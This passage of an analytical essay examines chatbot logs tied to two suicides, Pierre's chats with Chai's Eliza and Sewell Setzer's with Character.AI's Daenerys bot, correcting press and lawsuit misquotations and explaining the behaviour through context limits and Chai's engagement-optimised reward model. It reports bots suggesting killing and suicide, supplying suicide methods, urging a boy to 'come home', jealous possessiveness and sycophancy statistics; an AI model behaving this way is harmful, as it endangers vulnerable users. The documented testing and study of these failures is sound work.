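De Standaard's reporters created their own bot, Shirley, and pretended to be depressed. They sent Chai a screenshot no later than the week before La Libre's article appeared, so they were using the app within weeks of Pierre's death and before the company added a crisis notice. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, then suggested quitting work. When the reporter said that wouldn't help, the bot suggested a life of crime. The reporter liked the idea and asked for specifics, and the bot proposed killing someone. He offered his parents as victims, and Shirley replied that killing himself would be even better. When he asked whether the bot really thought he should, it told him to go ahead if he wanted to die. A second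 translation of the article, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, gives the same sequence in slightly different words.

In the part of the chat that De Standaard printed, Shirley brought up both killing and suicide before the reporter did. By that measure, the bot's replies are clearer evidence of steering than anything published from Pierre's chats. But the reporter encouraged the bot by welcoming the idea of crime and then naming victims. The newspaper also mentions earlier conversations about suicide without saying how many there were or how they went, and it doesn't describe the personality its reporters gave Shirley.

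Motherboard, Vice's technology section, ran its test after Chai had added the notice, and the bot gave reporters information about suicide methods. The article's opening paragraph says this took "very little prompting", but a later passage says it happened when they "explicitly prompted" the bot to help the user die. The later description is more informative because it shows that the tester raised the subject and the bot complied. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) adds that the bot first tried to talk the tester out of it. Supplying that information was dangerous, and arguably worse than anything Eliza wrote in the published excerpts, but it wasn't steering, because the tester had asked for it.

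These tests show that Chai's bots could encourage suicide, or assist with it, at about the time Pierre was using the app. That makes it easier to believe that a machine produced Eliza's side of the closing exchange unaided. But the tests can't establish what Eliza wrote to him, because his conversations had gone on for six weeks and involved love, religion and climate despair, while the reporters chatted only briefly and with a different setup.

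La Libre had the logs and regarded Eliza as dangerous, yet it printed nothing as blunt as Shirley's "go ahead" in the tests. The editors more likely found no direct instruction to die than withheld one out of caution, since they did print Eliza's question about why the man hadn't died sooner.

### What the press got wrong

Many people first heard of the case as a death caused by ChatGPT. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) made this error in its headline, although the article itself correctly named GPT-J. On 29 March the paper corrected its statement that OpenAI had developed the chatbot's technology. The mistake probably began with La Libre's own introduction, and it has persisted since the correction. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents,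 names GPT-J in its summary but calls Eliza a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" in the next paragraph. *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* wrongly credited GPT-J to Weizenbaum, who had written the original ELIZA more than fifty years earlier.

Naming the wrong product misleads readers about the conversations. Vice points out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to present itself as a being with emotions, while Chai had deliberately made its model more emotional. A promise to live with the user in paradise is therefore much less surprising from Chai's bot than it would have been from ChatGPT.

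Other reports describe Eliza's part in the death as more direct than the published lines show. Landymore's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* makes the strongest claim, while Euronews and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* are unclear about who said what.

| Report | What it says | What La Libre published |
|---|---|---|
| Landymore | Eliza repeatedly urged Pierre to kill himself, and this eventually drove him to offer the sacrifice | No line telling him to kill himself, and no account of what led up to the offer |
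| Euronews | Eliza encouraged him to act on his suicidal thoughts so that he could "join" her and they could live in paradise | The two phrases in separate places, one after talk of love and the other in the closing exchange |
| Euronews | Eliza led him to believe that his children were dead | One reply saying so, with no sign that he believed it |
| AI Incident Database | Eliza encouraged him to die to improve the health of the planet | Pierre's offer to die if Eliza would save the planet, without her answer |

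Euronews's spliced quotation is the most misleading of these because every word in it is genuine. It combines a promise and a question into a single instruction, which readers would reasonably assume Eliza wrote. The combined line may well be a correct guess at what "join me" meant to Pierre, but the article presents this interpretation as a direct quotation.

Landymore cautions, as most coverage did not, that the story rests mainly on the word of a grieving widow who may have been looking for something to blame. Her word is the main source for the sacrifice and Pierre's state of mind, but less so for Eliza's replies, which La Libre's journalists could check against the logs.

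## What did the Character.AI bots say to Sewell Setzer about suicide?

Setzer explicitly told at least two Character.AI bots that he was thinking of killing himself, and both argued against it. But when he talked to the Daenerys bot about coming home to her, it asked him to hurry. Much of the disagreement about the case comes from people quoting only one of these two kinds of conversation.

### When he named suicide

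The earliest published conversation in which Setzer explicitly mentioned suicide dates from September 2023, about five months after he joined the app. He had already told one therapist bot that he would never feel love from another person, and it had replied with platitudes about loneliness and looking on the bright side. In the September conversation, he told another therapist bot, called "Are-you-feeling-okay", that he was "just so done" and might kill himself.

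Barron prints much of the bot's reply. The bot began with "Please don't" and asked Setzer to think of the happy times he would miss. It suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline, and said his future self would be grateful. Setzer answered, "You really don't understand."

Here the bot gave only reasons to live and places to find help, so it did not steer Setzer toward suicide. Its response was still limited. Setzer had mentioned a means of suicide that he could reach at home, and a crisis counsellor would have asked about that almost at once, but the bot does not ask in any of the printed lines. It also left it entirely to a boy who felt misunderstood to act on its advice.

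That winter, Setzer told the Daenerys bot that he felt dead, in a way, and sometimes thought about killing himself. The bot described its eyes narrowing and its voice dropping to a dangerous whisper, and asked why the hell he would do that. He said it was so he could be free from the world and from himself. The Telegraph's *A 14-year-old boy fell in love with a flirty AI chatbot* (2024) prints the bot's next reply: "Don't talk like that. I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." The bot added that it would die if it lost him. Setzer wrote that he smiled, and suggested that they could die together and be free together.

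The Telegraph's extract stops there, under a headline saying he killed himself so they could "die together". But in Barron's account the bot never accepted the suggestion. It asked why he wanted to die. Setzer wrote that he hated himself and the way he looked, that he wasn't good enough for Daenerys, and that if he died he could forget everything. The bot replied with dismay and asked if he had a plan. He said he would commit some horrible crime and be executed for it. Barron points out that this death belonged to *Game of Thrones*, not suburban Orlando, and wonders whether the boy's feelings and his persona's were merging.

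The bot contradicted Setzer from the start of this conversation, so the view that it validated his suicidal thoughts doesn't fit here. It responded as a lover in a drama would, with a whisper and a threat. By saying "or leave me," it presented suicide as a kind of desertion. It also said it would die without him, which brought its own death into the conversation. Setzer was the one who proposed that they die together, but his reply began with "Then" and built on what the bot had said about its own death.

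The bot's question about a plan was reasonable, since crisis counsellors ask the same thing, but its handling of the answer was not. Within a few minutes the two were back in sexual role-play, and the first line Barron quotes from it is the bot's. Setzer joined in, and the talk of suicide faded.

The company has argued in court that the bot explicitly discouraged Setzer from suicide, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025). That is a fair description of the two conversations above.

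### Did the bot keep bringing it up?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Garcia, 2024) alleges that on at least one occasion, after Setzer expressed suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys bot continued to bring them up "over and over". The complaint doesn't date the conversation.

The complaint illustrates this with screenshots. The Independent's *The disturbing messages shared between AI Chatbot and teen* (2024) transcribes one in which the bot asks, "Have you been actually considering suicide?" The complaint says that in the same conversation the bot asked whether he had a plan. Both questions came after Setzer had raised suicide. A worried friend might ask the same things, and "actually" suggests a check on whether he was serious.

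The complaint alleges in paragraph 171 that the bot kept raising suicide with Setzer, but not that he had tried to drop the subject. Paragraph 119 does describe a user being steered back to suicide when he wanted to talk about something else, but as an example of what the app's design could do to "a child". The winter exchange is the only published one that shows how a conversation about suicide ended, and in it the bot moved off the subject as readily as Setzer did.

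Kentucky's attorney general also sued the company in January 2026 and reused the screenshots. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026) introduces them by saying that Setzer expressed suicidal thoughts "which the chatbot echoed". This accuses the chatbot of validating his thoughts rather than steering him toward suicide, but it fits the text no better, because the chatbot asked him whether he was really considering suicide, which isn't echoing him.

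It is unclear whether the conversation in the complaint is the same as the winter one. In both, the bot asked about a plan, but the answers differ. Barron reports the fantasy of crime and execution, while Garcia's lawyers report that Setzer was considering something and didn't know whether it would work or be painless. Both answers called for an adult's help, whether he gave them in one long conversation or two separate ones.

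### The shortened quotation

The bot's reply to those doubts has become the most notorious line in the case, apart from the final exchange. Garcia's lawyers quote it in paragraph 172 of the complaint as "That's not a reason not to go through with it."

Read on its own, the line is appalling. A boy mentions something that is holding him back from suicide, and the bot tells him that it shouldn't. On that reading, the bot would be plainly steering him toward suicide, because suicide had already been mentioned in the conversation and there would be no code or love story to interpret.

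The screenshot shows more of the reply. In The Independent's transcription, the bot first says, "Don't talk that way." The disputed sentence comes next, in slightly different words: "That's not a good reason to not go through with it." The bot then says, "You can't think like that! You're better than that!"

The lawyers' version therefore leaves out three sentences of protest and the word "good". Calling something "not a good reason" leaves room for better ones, while "not a reason" dismisses it. The full line may mean that fear of pain is a poor reason to stay alive when Setzer had better ones, such as his own worth. Or the model may have mixed up its negatives and produced the opposite of "that's not a good reason to go through with it". People make this mistake too, and the sentences on either side fit this reading well.

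The reply that opens "Don't talk that way" was very probably badly worded dissuasion. In the winter conversation, the same bot used nearly the same opening, "Don't talk like that", and went on to say that it wouldn't let him hurt himself. No other published reply to explicit talk of suicide encourages him. The Independent printed the whole reply but read it as encouragement, writing that the bot "urged him not to be deterred". The grammar allows that reading, because "Don't talk that way" could be a rebuke for hesitating, and "You're better than that!" could be what a coach shouts at a nervous athlete.

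The bad wording was still a serious fault. The bot had asked a 14-year-old whether he had a plan to kill himself, and adults still can't agree on what the middle sentence of its reply to him meant. Setzer had no reason to study the reply as a lawyer or a journalist would, and if he took that sentence literally, he read that his doubts need not stop him.

Garcia's lawyers showed the context by including the screenshots in the complaint, but the short version was easier to repeat. LADbible, a popular British news site, printed it without the surrounding sentences. LADbible also gave the reply about narrowed eyes and a dangerous whisper as another example of the bot's "distressing messages", although the bot was objecting to suicide in that reply.

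### "Just … come home"

The coded conversations went very differently. Late in 2023, Setzer apologised to the Daenerys bot for taking so long and promised that everything would be okay once they were together. The bot asked him to promise not to leave when that happened, and added, "I can't do this alone anymore." He replied that he couldn't take the loneliness either. He wrote that he hadn't been functioning right but would finally be okay when they saw each other. The bot answered, "Just … get here. As quickly as possible. Please." Then it wrote, "Just … come home."

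Barron says that Setzer was the first to mention "coming home". But in the lines Barron quotes, Setzer writes only about being together and seeing each other, and the words "come home" first appear in the bot's message. Setzer may have used them earlier, in a part of the chat that Barron read but didn't quote. Setzer seems to have introduced the idea of a reunion, but either he or the bot could have introduced the phrase.

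In this extract, the bot did more than reflect Setzer's mood. It was the first to complain of being alone, and his "either" shows him agreeing. He had promised to come without saying when, and the bot added the urgency by asking him to come as quickly as possible.

The best evidence on whether "home" already meant death is a passage in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), probably from the same conversation. In it, Setzer says he won't do something, apparently hurt himself, and adds, "I'll keep living and trying to get back to you". He means to get back to Daenerys while staying alive. He also asks the bot not to hurt itself, and it promises not to.

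If the two passages belong together, the bot urged him to come home and, a few messages later, expressed pleasure that he would go on living. Nothing in the conversation suggests that these messages conflict. In the story, home was a place a living man could travel to, and the queen who begged him to hurry also wanted him alive. This is strong evidence for role-play immersion and against the idea that the bot used "come home" as code for suicide.

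But the same message from Setzer contains a warning, because he calls the world he is in now cruel and says he is meaningless in it. So the home he was trying to reach was in some other world. He didn't explain how he would get there, and the bot didn't ask, though he could have meant by dying.

Straight after Setzer described himself as meaningless, the bot asked him for one more promise. He offered to do anything, and it told him not to entertain "the romantic or sexual interests of other women". A friend would have wanted to talk about why he felt meaningless. The demand has no direct connection with suicide, but it counts against the view that the bot only mirrored him, because nothing he had written in the extract called for it and the bot introduced the jealousy.

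### The journal and "shifting"

According to the complaint, Setzer wrote in an undated journal entry that he and Daenerys both became depressed and went "crazy" when they were apart, as if she went on living while the app was closed. In another entry, he listed things he was grateful for, including his own life, not being lonely, and his experiences with her.

In later entries, after his parents took his phone on 23 February 2024, he wrote that he stayed in his room because there he began to "detach from 'reality'" and felt more at peace and closer to "Dany". He reminded himself that she loved only him and was waiting. He hoped to "heal soon, and shift soon", and wrote about finding the courage to leave this reality. In one entry he wrote, "I will shift to Westeros today." The last entry is one sentence about shifting, written 29 times.

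Setzer probably didn't invent the term "shifting", which many teenagers on TikTok and Reddit have used since about 2020 for attempts to move their awareness into a fictional world, usually by relaxing and repeating or writing out a phrase. They generally expect to come back, and the practice doesn't involve dying. Where Setzer learned the word hasn't been published, but a sentence copied out 29 times looks very much like one of these exercises.

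So he may at first have meant something like an intense daydream. By the end he evidently meant more, since daydreaming doesn't take courage and on the day he died he turned to something he knew could kill him. He most likely came to see death as the way to make the shift, perhaps after the exercises had failed. Garcia believes something similar. She told AFP, in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2025), that her son thought "he would be with her after he died".

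Accounts differ on whether he thought Daenerys was real. Garcia's complaint says he lacked the maturity to understand that the bot wasn't real. The Telegraph, drawing on the *New York Times*, says he knew he wasn't talking to a real person. Both could be partly right. The journal places Daenerys in Westeros, and he could have known that software was writing the messages and still believed, or half believed, that a real Daenerys was waiting in another reality.

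Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, says the app repeatedly steered the conversation back to "'shifting' dimensions" as well as to suicide. No published message supports the claim about shifting so far. The word appears only in his journal, not in any of the chats that Barron, the court, The Telegraph or The Independent printed. The lawyers may still be right, because they have seen more of the chats than the public has. If the bot did talk to him about shifting, it reinforced the belief that seems to have made death look like a journey, which would be far worse than any reply quoted so far.

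The journal is also evidence only of what Setzer meant. He wrote it by hand in his bedroom, and the model had no access to it. A person who had read both the journal and the chats would have found "I will come home to you" terrifying, but the model had only the chats, or whatever part of them the software supplied.

### Did the wording decide the answer?

Barron's main finding about the chats is that the Daenerys bot's replies depended on Setzer's choice of words. If he typed "kill" or "suicide", it tried to dissuade him, in one case by saying that it could never forgive itself if he ended his life. If he wrote that he was "trying to get to you" or would see it soon, it told him to get there. The published exchanges with the Daenerys bot can be set against this:

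| When | What Setzer wrote | Did he name death or self-harm? | How the bot answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | They would soon be together | No | It asked him to come home quickly |
| Late 2023, probably the same chat | He would keep living and try to get back | Yes, as something he would not do | It promised not to hurt itself, then asked for loyalty |
| Winter 2023–24 | He sometimes thought about killing himself | Yes | It said it would not let him |
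| Same chat | They could die together and be free | Yes | It asked why he wanted to die |
| Undated | He was considering something but had doubts | Yes, earlier in the chat | It protested, with one garbled sentence |
| 28 February 2024 | He would come home, perhaps right now | Not in the published lines | It asked him to come as soon as possible, then said "please do" |

Every row fits, unless one accepts The Independent's reading of the garbled reply. The most telling case is Setzer's suggestion that they die together. He seems to have acted on the same idea in February, that death would unite him with Daenerys and set him free. The bot asked what was wrong when he used the word "die" in the winter, but welcomed the idea in February, when he called it coming home. Both messages were about reunion, and the obvious difference between them is that only one mentioned death.

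Six passages are very few for ten months of almost daily chat, and people with a case to make or a story to tell selected them, so they may not be representative. Barron had read many more and writes as though the pattern was regular, but he doesn't say how many exchanges he checked or whether he found exceptions.

Barron also overstates one part of the finding when he writes that the bot "would openly persuade him to go for it" when Setzer used the coded phrases. This assumes that "it" always meant suicide, which is reasonable for the last evening, but in late 2023 Setzer used the phrases while promising to keep living. The claim that the bot persuaded him also needs evidence. The bot did appeal to him, for example by saying that it couldn't go on alone, but Setzer had already said he was coming, so the appeals may have strengthened a wish without creating it.

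Stated more carefully, the finding is that the bot opposed suicide whenever Setzer mentioned it explicitly but always welcomed a reunion, and that by the end he was using the language of reunion to refer to suicide.

The character was consistent throughout. "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me" and "come home" are both things a possessive lover would say to keep someone close. The bot objected when Setzer talked of killing himself, which in the role-play meant leaving, but encouraged him when he talked of coming home, which meant arriving. Explaining why the model didn't connect the two would require looking at how developers build and train such systems, but the chats show no sign that the bot switched from opposing his suicide to supporting it.

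### The last messages

By the evening of 28 February, Setzer had been without his phone for five days. According to The Telegraph, he told the bot he missed it and called it his "baby sister", and it replied that it missed its "sweet brother" too.

The court's text of the exchange that followed is slightly fuller than the version most newspapers used. Setzer promised to come home and said how much he loved Dany. The bot called him "Daenero", said it loved him too, and wrote, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The bot replied, "... please do my sweet king".

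The detective who unlocked Setzer's phone found searches and photographs showing that he was preparing to die. Character.AI was the last thing open on the screen, so these almost certainly came before the end of the chat, and the bot's final replies didn't give him the idea.

They may still have mattered to him. He could have acted without writing to anyone, but he opened the app, and Garcia says he told the bot he was scared. "What if I told you" is also a tentative way to announce something, and it invites the other person to be glad or alarmed, or at least to ask what he means.

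One reading is that the bot was playing a romantic scene, the next moment in a long-running love story. The names "Daenero" and "my sweet king" both come from that story. None of the four messages mentions death, and the bot had told him to come home before, probably in the same conversation in which he promised to live. A writer given only these lines and asked to continue them would have the queen say yes.

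The bot missed a warning. Over the winter, Setzer had told it that he thought about killing himself and that they might die together. Now he was frightened and offering to come at once to a place that doesn't exist. Anyone who remembered the earlier messages would have been alarmed, but nobody has published how much of that chat the software was still supplying to the model that night. It's also unclear how frightened he sounded, because Garcia described his frightened message without quoting it.

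The withheld message from his last minutes could settle this. If he wrote openly about dying before the bot said "please do", the bot had a clear warning and its reply can't be read as innocent. There is some reason to doubt that he did, because in Barron's account the bot had protested every other time he was explicit.

Setzer promised to come to the bot but didn't say when. The bot asked him to come "as soon as possible." When he offered to come "right now," it said please. By then he meant dying when he spoke of coming, so in practice the bot was asking him to die soon, though a stranger could not have known this from the published lines.

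The romantic scene best explains the bot's replies, and "invitation" describes them accurately. They count as steering in a limited sense, because they added urgency to something Setzer had brought up himself. The evidence is weaker than it is for Eliza, which had asked Pierre about dying shortly before it asked whether he still wanted to join it. In Setzer's published last lines, only he knew what "home" meant.

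In the published chats, the bot protested when Setzer explicitly confessed suicidal thoughts, and said "come home" when he talked of a reunion. Some retellings rearrange these lines and lose the difference. Garcia told the Senate that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot urged him to "come home". Malay Mail's report gives the same sequence, and starts the final exchange with Setzer's question about coming home right now, omitting the promise he made before it. In paragraph 185 of the complaint, the lawyers are more exact, writing that he told Dany he was coming home and that she encouraged it.

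### Did a bot tell him to kill himself?

Many people have heard that a chatbot encouraged Sewell Setzer to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025) opens with the belief of his mother, Megan Garcia, that he would have lived if a chatbot had not urched him to kill himself. When she sued, Tech Justice Law said it had evidence of a chatbot "actively encouraging suicidal ideation".

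No published message from any Character.AI bot tells Setzer to kill himself, so the claim that one did is false on the present evidence. The closest any message comes to this is the sentence about not having a good reason, but the surrounding words discourage suicide.

The claim that the bot urged Setzer to kill himself is more defensible as a description of how he understood its words. He had come to use "home" for a place he would reach by dying, and when he told the bot he could go there at once, it said "please". His mother, reading those lines after his death, can reasonably say that the bot urged him to do it. But he had supplied that meaning himself, partly in a journal the bot never saw, and in the published chats the same bot argued with him whenever he wrote plainly about dying.

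The chats that Garcia's lawyers have cited but the public can't read could contain worse messages. But the lawyers have had good reason to quote the most damaging line they could find, and the evidence they single out as most significant is something Setzer wrote to the bot. If they had found a reply telling him outright to kill himself, they would probably have singled that out instead.

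## Why did the bots answer as they did?

The Daenerys bot protested when Setzer wrote about dying and begged him to hurry when he wrote about coming home. These replies don't contradict each other, because no opinion about suicide lay behind them. A language model produces text that is likely to come next, and "die" and "home" usually appear in different kinds of scene. This explains much of what both bots wrote. The rest depends on how each company trained its models or selected their replies, and Chai has published far more about this than Character.AI.

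### What the model had to go on

The character's description narrows the range of likely replies before the user types anything. "A queen devoted to her absent lover" makes tender and jealous lines likely and unrelated replies, such as tax advice, very unlikely. The same model writes differently when given a different description. One of Setzer's therapist bots suggested a suicide hotline, as therapists in print tend to do, but no published message from Daenerys mentions one.

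The conversation soon influences the model more than the character's description does, because there is so much more of it. Each tender message is another example of how the character talks, and the model predicts that the next line will resemble the earlier ones. The bot wrote many of those examples itself. According to the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a tester for Garcia's lawyers posed as a child in a role-play with a bot called "CEO". The tester wrote 80 words and the bot wrote 4,135, so by the end the model had written 98% of the text it was continuing.

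Once a story has built up over a long conversation, it is hard to stop. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, trace this process through a two-hour conversation in February 2023 between Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Kevin Roose, the journalist who later reported on Setzer's chats. The bot began as a polite search tool. After Roose asked several questions that assumed it had feelings, its replies became emotional and almost childlike, and eventually it declared its love for him. He tried to change the subject but failed until he asked it to go back into search mode and help him buy a rake.

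These literary scholars were reading a transcript and can't see what happened inside the model, but their explanation is plausible. The chatbot could stay in its lovesick character when Roose raised other topics, whereas a request for a garden tool belonged to a different kind of document. The episode also counts against the idea that chatbots only mirror their users, since by then Roose was trying hard to talk about something other than love.

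### One love scene with two last lines

In this invented example, a bot plays Ilse, a lighthouse keeper whose lover is away at sea, and she and the user have exchanged two hundred messages of longing. Two versions of the chat are identical except for the user's last message, which is "I want to kill myself" in one and "I could come home right now" in the other. The percentages are also invented, but their order is what one would expect from a model trained on a lot of fiction.

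| What Ilse's next message does | After "I want to kill myself" | After "I could come home right now" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleads with him to stay alive | 75% | 0% |
| Asks what is wrong or what he means | 17% | 3% |
| Steps out of the story to give a helpline | 5% | 0% |
| Urges him to come to her | 2% | 97% |
| Encourages him to die | 1% | 0% |

In the middle column, one line changes the direction of a two-hundred-line conversation, because a reply has to make sense as an answer to the message just before it. It would be very odd for a fictional lover to ignore "I want to kill myself." The replies still rarely mention a helpline, because love scenes hardly ever contain one. In the last column, the user's message fits everything before it, so the bot continues the story.

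The 3% depends on how likely it is that "home" hides another meaning. Call that probability $P(d)$, where $d$ stands for "he means death". The chance that Ilse shows any alarm is then

$$P(\text{alarm}) = P(d)\,P(\text{alarm}\mid d) + \big(1-P(d)\big)\,P(\text{alarm}\mid \text{not } d)$$

Suppose that lovers in stories who say they are coming home mean death 1% of the time, that Ilse shows alarm in 90% of those scenes, and that she does so in 2% of the ordinary ones. The total is about 3%. (The model doesn't work through this sum, but its probabilities behave roughly as if it did.)

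If the user confessed to suicidal thoughts earlier in the same text, and this raises $P(d)$ to 20%, the chance of alarm also rises to about 20%. So even a model whose prediction reflects the warning will tell him to come home about four times in five.

A counsellor who thought there was a one-in-five chance that a caller meant suicide would ask every time, because asking does little harm and a missed warning could lead to a death. Next-word prediction doesn't take those consequences into account. A model trained only to predict the next word gives an alarmed reply about as often as one appears in similar scenes in its training text. Developers can correct for this with further training or a separate filter, but they have to do it deliberately.

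The calculation also assumes that the confession is still in the text given to the model. GPT-J, the model Chai started from, can process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. Most of Pierre's six weeks of conversation with Eliza must have been outside that limit at any given moment, unless Chai's software added a summary of it to the text.

### What Chai selected for

In March 2023, the month in which La Libre broke Pierre's story, Chai's engineers released a paper on keeping users in conversation. Irvine and colleagues argue that the property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so they looked for signs of engagement in what users already did:

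- **Carrying on.** In each conversation, they counted the bot's last message or last few messages as failures, because the user had then left, and all the earlier ones as successes.
- **Asking for another reply.** If the user pressed the button to regenerate a message, that message counted as a failure.
- **Star ratings.** The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies. Users gave the top mark 84% of the time, so the ratings carried little information, and they proved the least useful of the signals.

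The engineers then trained a second model, a version of GPT-2 much smaller than the chatbot, to predict these labels. This reward model takes in a candidate reply $r$ and the recent conversation, and returns a score:

$$R(r) = P(\text{engaging} \mid r, \text{recent conversation})$$

For each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. Writing eight or sixteen candidates made conversations even longer, but it cost more and slowed the replies, which drove users away. One extra second of waiting cut conversation length by 3%.

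The engineers measured the effect on loyalty by randomly assigning new users to groups and following them for thirty days. One group talked to a chatbot without a reward model, and the others talked to chatbots with reward models trained on different labels. The gains below are relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
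|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, with more training data, the average conversation grew by up to 70%.

In the first two rows, choosing replies that people answer made each conversation longer, but choosing replies that people don't reject did more to bring them back a month later. The reward model may have produced these gains by favoring questions, which are an easy way to get an answer, and agreement, which is an easy way to avoid rejection. This is a guess, because Irvine and colleagues didn't count either one. But it would fit Eliza's behavior fairly well, since she asked six questions in her last seven messages and, according to La Libre, never contradicted Pierre.

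This kind of selection can make an occasional type of reply the usual one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being flattering, and the reward model always scores flattering replies highest, a user who is shown the best of four attempts will see a flattering reply 59% of the time.

The paper does not measure whether a conversation helped the user. Under its measures, a message that sends someone to a helpline may well count as a failure, because a person who takes the advice closes the app. The reward model also used only about the last 256 tokens, perhaps 200 words, and doubling that made no measurable difference to conversation length. If a user mentioned suicide and then talked about something else for a page, the mention would not affect the next reply's score.

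Chai's reward model would presumably learn to score encouragement to die low, because most people would be horrified by such a message and regenerate it or leave. But the danger is that a person in Pierre's state might answer a question about joining Eliza in paradise very readily, and a system trained on everyone's behaviour would have no basis for treating that answer as a bad sign.

Nobody has shown that this system chose the replies Pierre saw. Some users in the experiments had a version without it, and he may have been one of them. The underlying model may also have changed while he was using the chatbot. According to Chai Research's timeline, the company deployed its first in-house model, with six billion parameters, in February 2023.

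Chai's founders were open about their aims. Besides Thomas Rialan's remark about making the model more emotional and fun, Vice quoted William Beauchamp describing a "model that they can love" and saying that some users had asked to marry their bots. The founders also said they had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Chai Research uses that name for its published method on its blog. Strictly speaking, reinforcement learning would have changed the chatbot itself, whereas the published method left it unchanged and discarded three of its four replies. This makes little difference to users, who see only the remaining reply.

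### What Character.AI trained on

Character.AI has published nothing as detailed. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer told the *Washington Post* in October 2022 that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form". Garcia's lawyers quote the remark in their complaint. If he meant it literally, the early bots had relatively little training to stop them from continuing a scene wherever it led.

Character.AI very probably used its users' chats to improve its models. The complaint, citing Axios, says the company described a "closed-loop strategy" of feeding usage data back into training. The venture capital firm a16z, which led a $150 million investment in the company, praised the "magical data feedback loop" available to businesses that connect user engagement to their models. Companies normally train on chats in large batches and release the result as a new version, so Barron's claim that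 the model learned to make itself more engaging every time somebody used the product is very unlikely to be literally true. When Daenerys seemed to learn about Setzer from one message to the next, it was probably because his messages were in the text the model was continuing.

We don't know what the training rewarded. Rewards for staying in character, for longer sessions and for high ratings would each have shaped the bots differently. A summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says Character.AI trained its Kaiju models with reinforcement learning on user feedback, but this is second-hand and doesn't say what feedback counted as good. Garcia's lawyers allege that Character.AI trained on sexual chats with children, including Setzer's, and that users' chats had economic value for the company even when the product was doing the most harm. Their complaint contains no direct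 evidence for either claim.

The lawyers did run tests. Besides the character who kissed a tester although her definition ruled it out, they created "Maggie Lawson", who was supposed to refuse to tell stories but told one as soon as a tester asked. A character called "Clean Talker" was supposed never to swear, but it immediately supplied a list of curse words when asked for one. In a new chat, it was reluctant at first but then supplied some.

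The tests support the view that a character's definition is more text for the model to continue, not a rule that the software enforces. The user's request and the model's training also affect the reply and can outweigh the definition. Chance matters too, since the same character answered the same request differently in the two Clean Talker chats. The complaint goes further, concluding that users' control over their characters is a fiction and that the company decides how every bot behaves. All this testing took about two hours, and the lawyers chose which results to print.

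One test is much closer to Setzer's case. In June 2024 a tester posing as a 13-year-old told a bot, "I don't want to be here anymore." The bot expressed worry that something bad might happen and said it was too dangerous, then invited the user to come to its reality. The lawyers say this proves that the system recognised the danger. The reply may equally follow a stock scene from fantasy fiction, in which a lover warns that crossing between worlds is dangerous but eventually agrees to it. The tester had none of Setzer's ten months of history and still got a very similar invitation, so his long romance with Daenerys wasn't necessary to produce it.

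### Google had met the problem before

The people who built Character.AI already knew about the difficulty with coded talk. Shazeer and his co-founder Daniel De Freitas had been the lead engineers on Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in February 2020 and never released. Former team members told Barron, on condition of anonymity, that early versions would list suicide methods for anyone who asked. The engineers fixed that, and they could also easily get the chatbot to respond properly when a user spoke explicitly of wanting to die.

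Metaphor and euphemism, which suicidal people often use, were much harder. One of the former employees called suicide "a big, big, big discussion". Romal Thoppilan, the project's head of safety, wrote a memo on how the model should handle such conversations, but Google's leaders remained worried and lowered the project's priority in 2021. Thoppilan then joined Shazeer and De Freitas at Character.AI.

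The account comes from unnamed people recalling internal arguments several years later, and Google also had commercial reasons for holding Meena back. Still, the problem they describe, from years before Setzer opened the app, is almost exactly the pattern in his chats. Character.AI's bots more or less handled the explicit case, which was the easy one. The public record doesn't show whether the founders tried to solve the harder one at their new company.

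### Sycophancy in the logs of delusional spirals

Pierre and Setzer left too little text for statistical analysis. The closest larger sample comes from people whose long conversations with chatbots ended in delusions. Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such users for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). They drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, had a language model apply them, and checked a sample by hand.

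Most of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, over 70% according to one passage of the paper and over 80% according to another. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because one of the most common signs was summarising what the user had just said, which good therapists also do. Stronger evidence of sycophancy is that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

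After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after others. This is partly because romantic messages tend to occur in conversations that are already romantic. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters, which is uncomfortably close to what seems to have happened to Setzer.

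The users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can miss the many euphemisms people use for suicide, so it would probably not have counted a message like "I could come home right now".

These users had come forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model newer than any Pierre or Setzer used. The percentages therefore don't apply to Chai or Character.AI, but the way influence moves through a long conversation may. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using largely the same logs.

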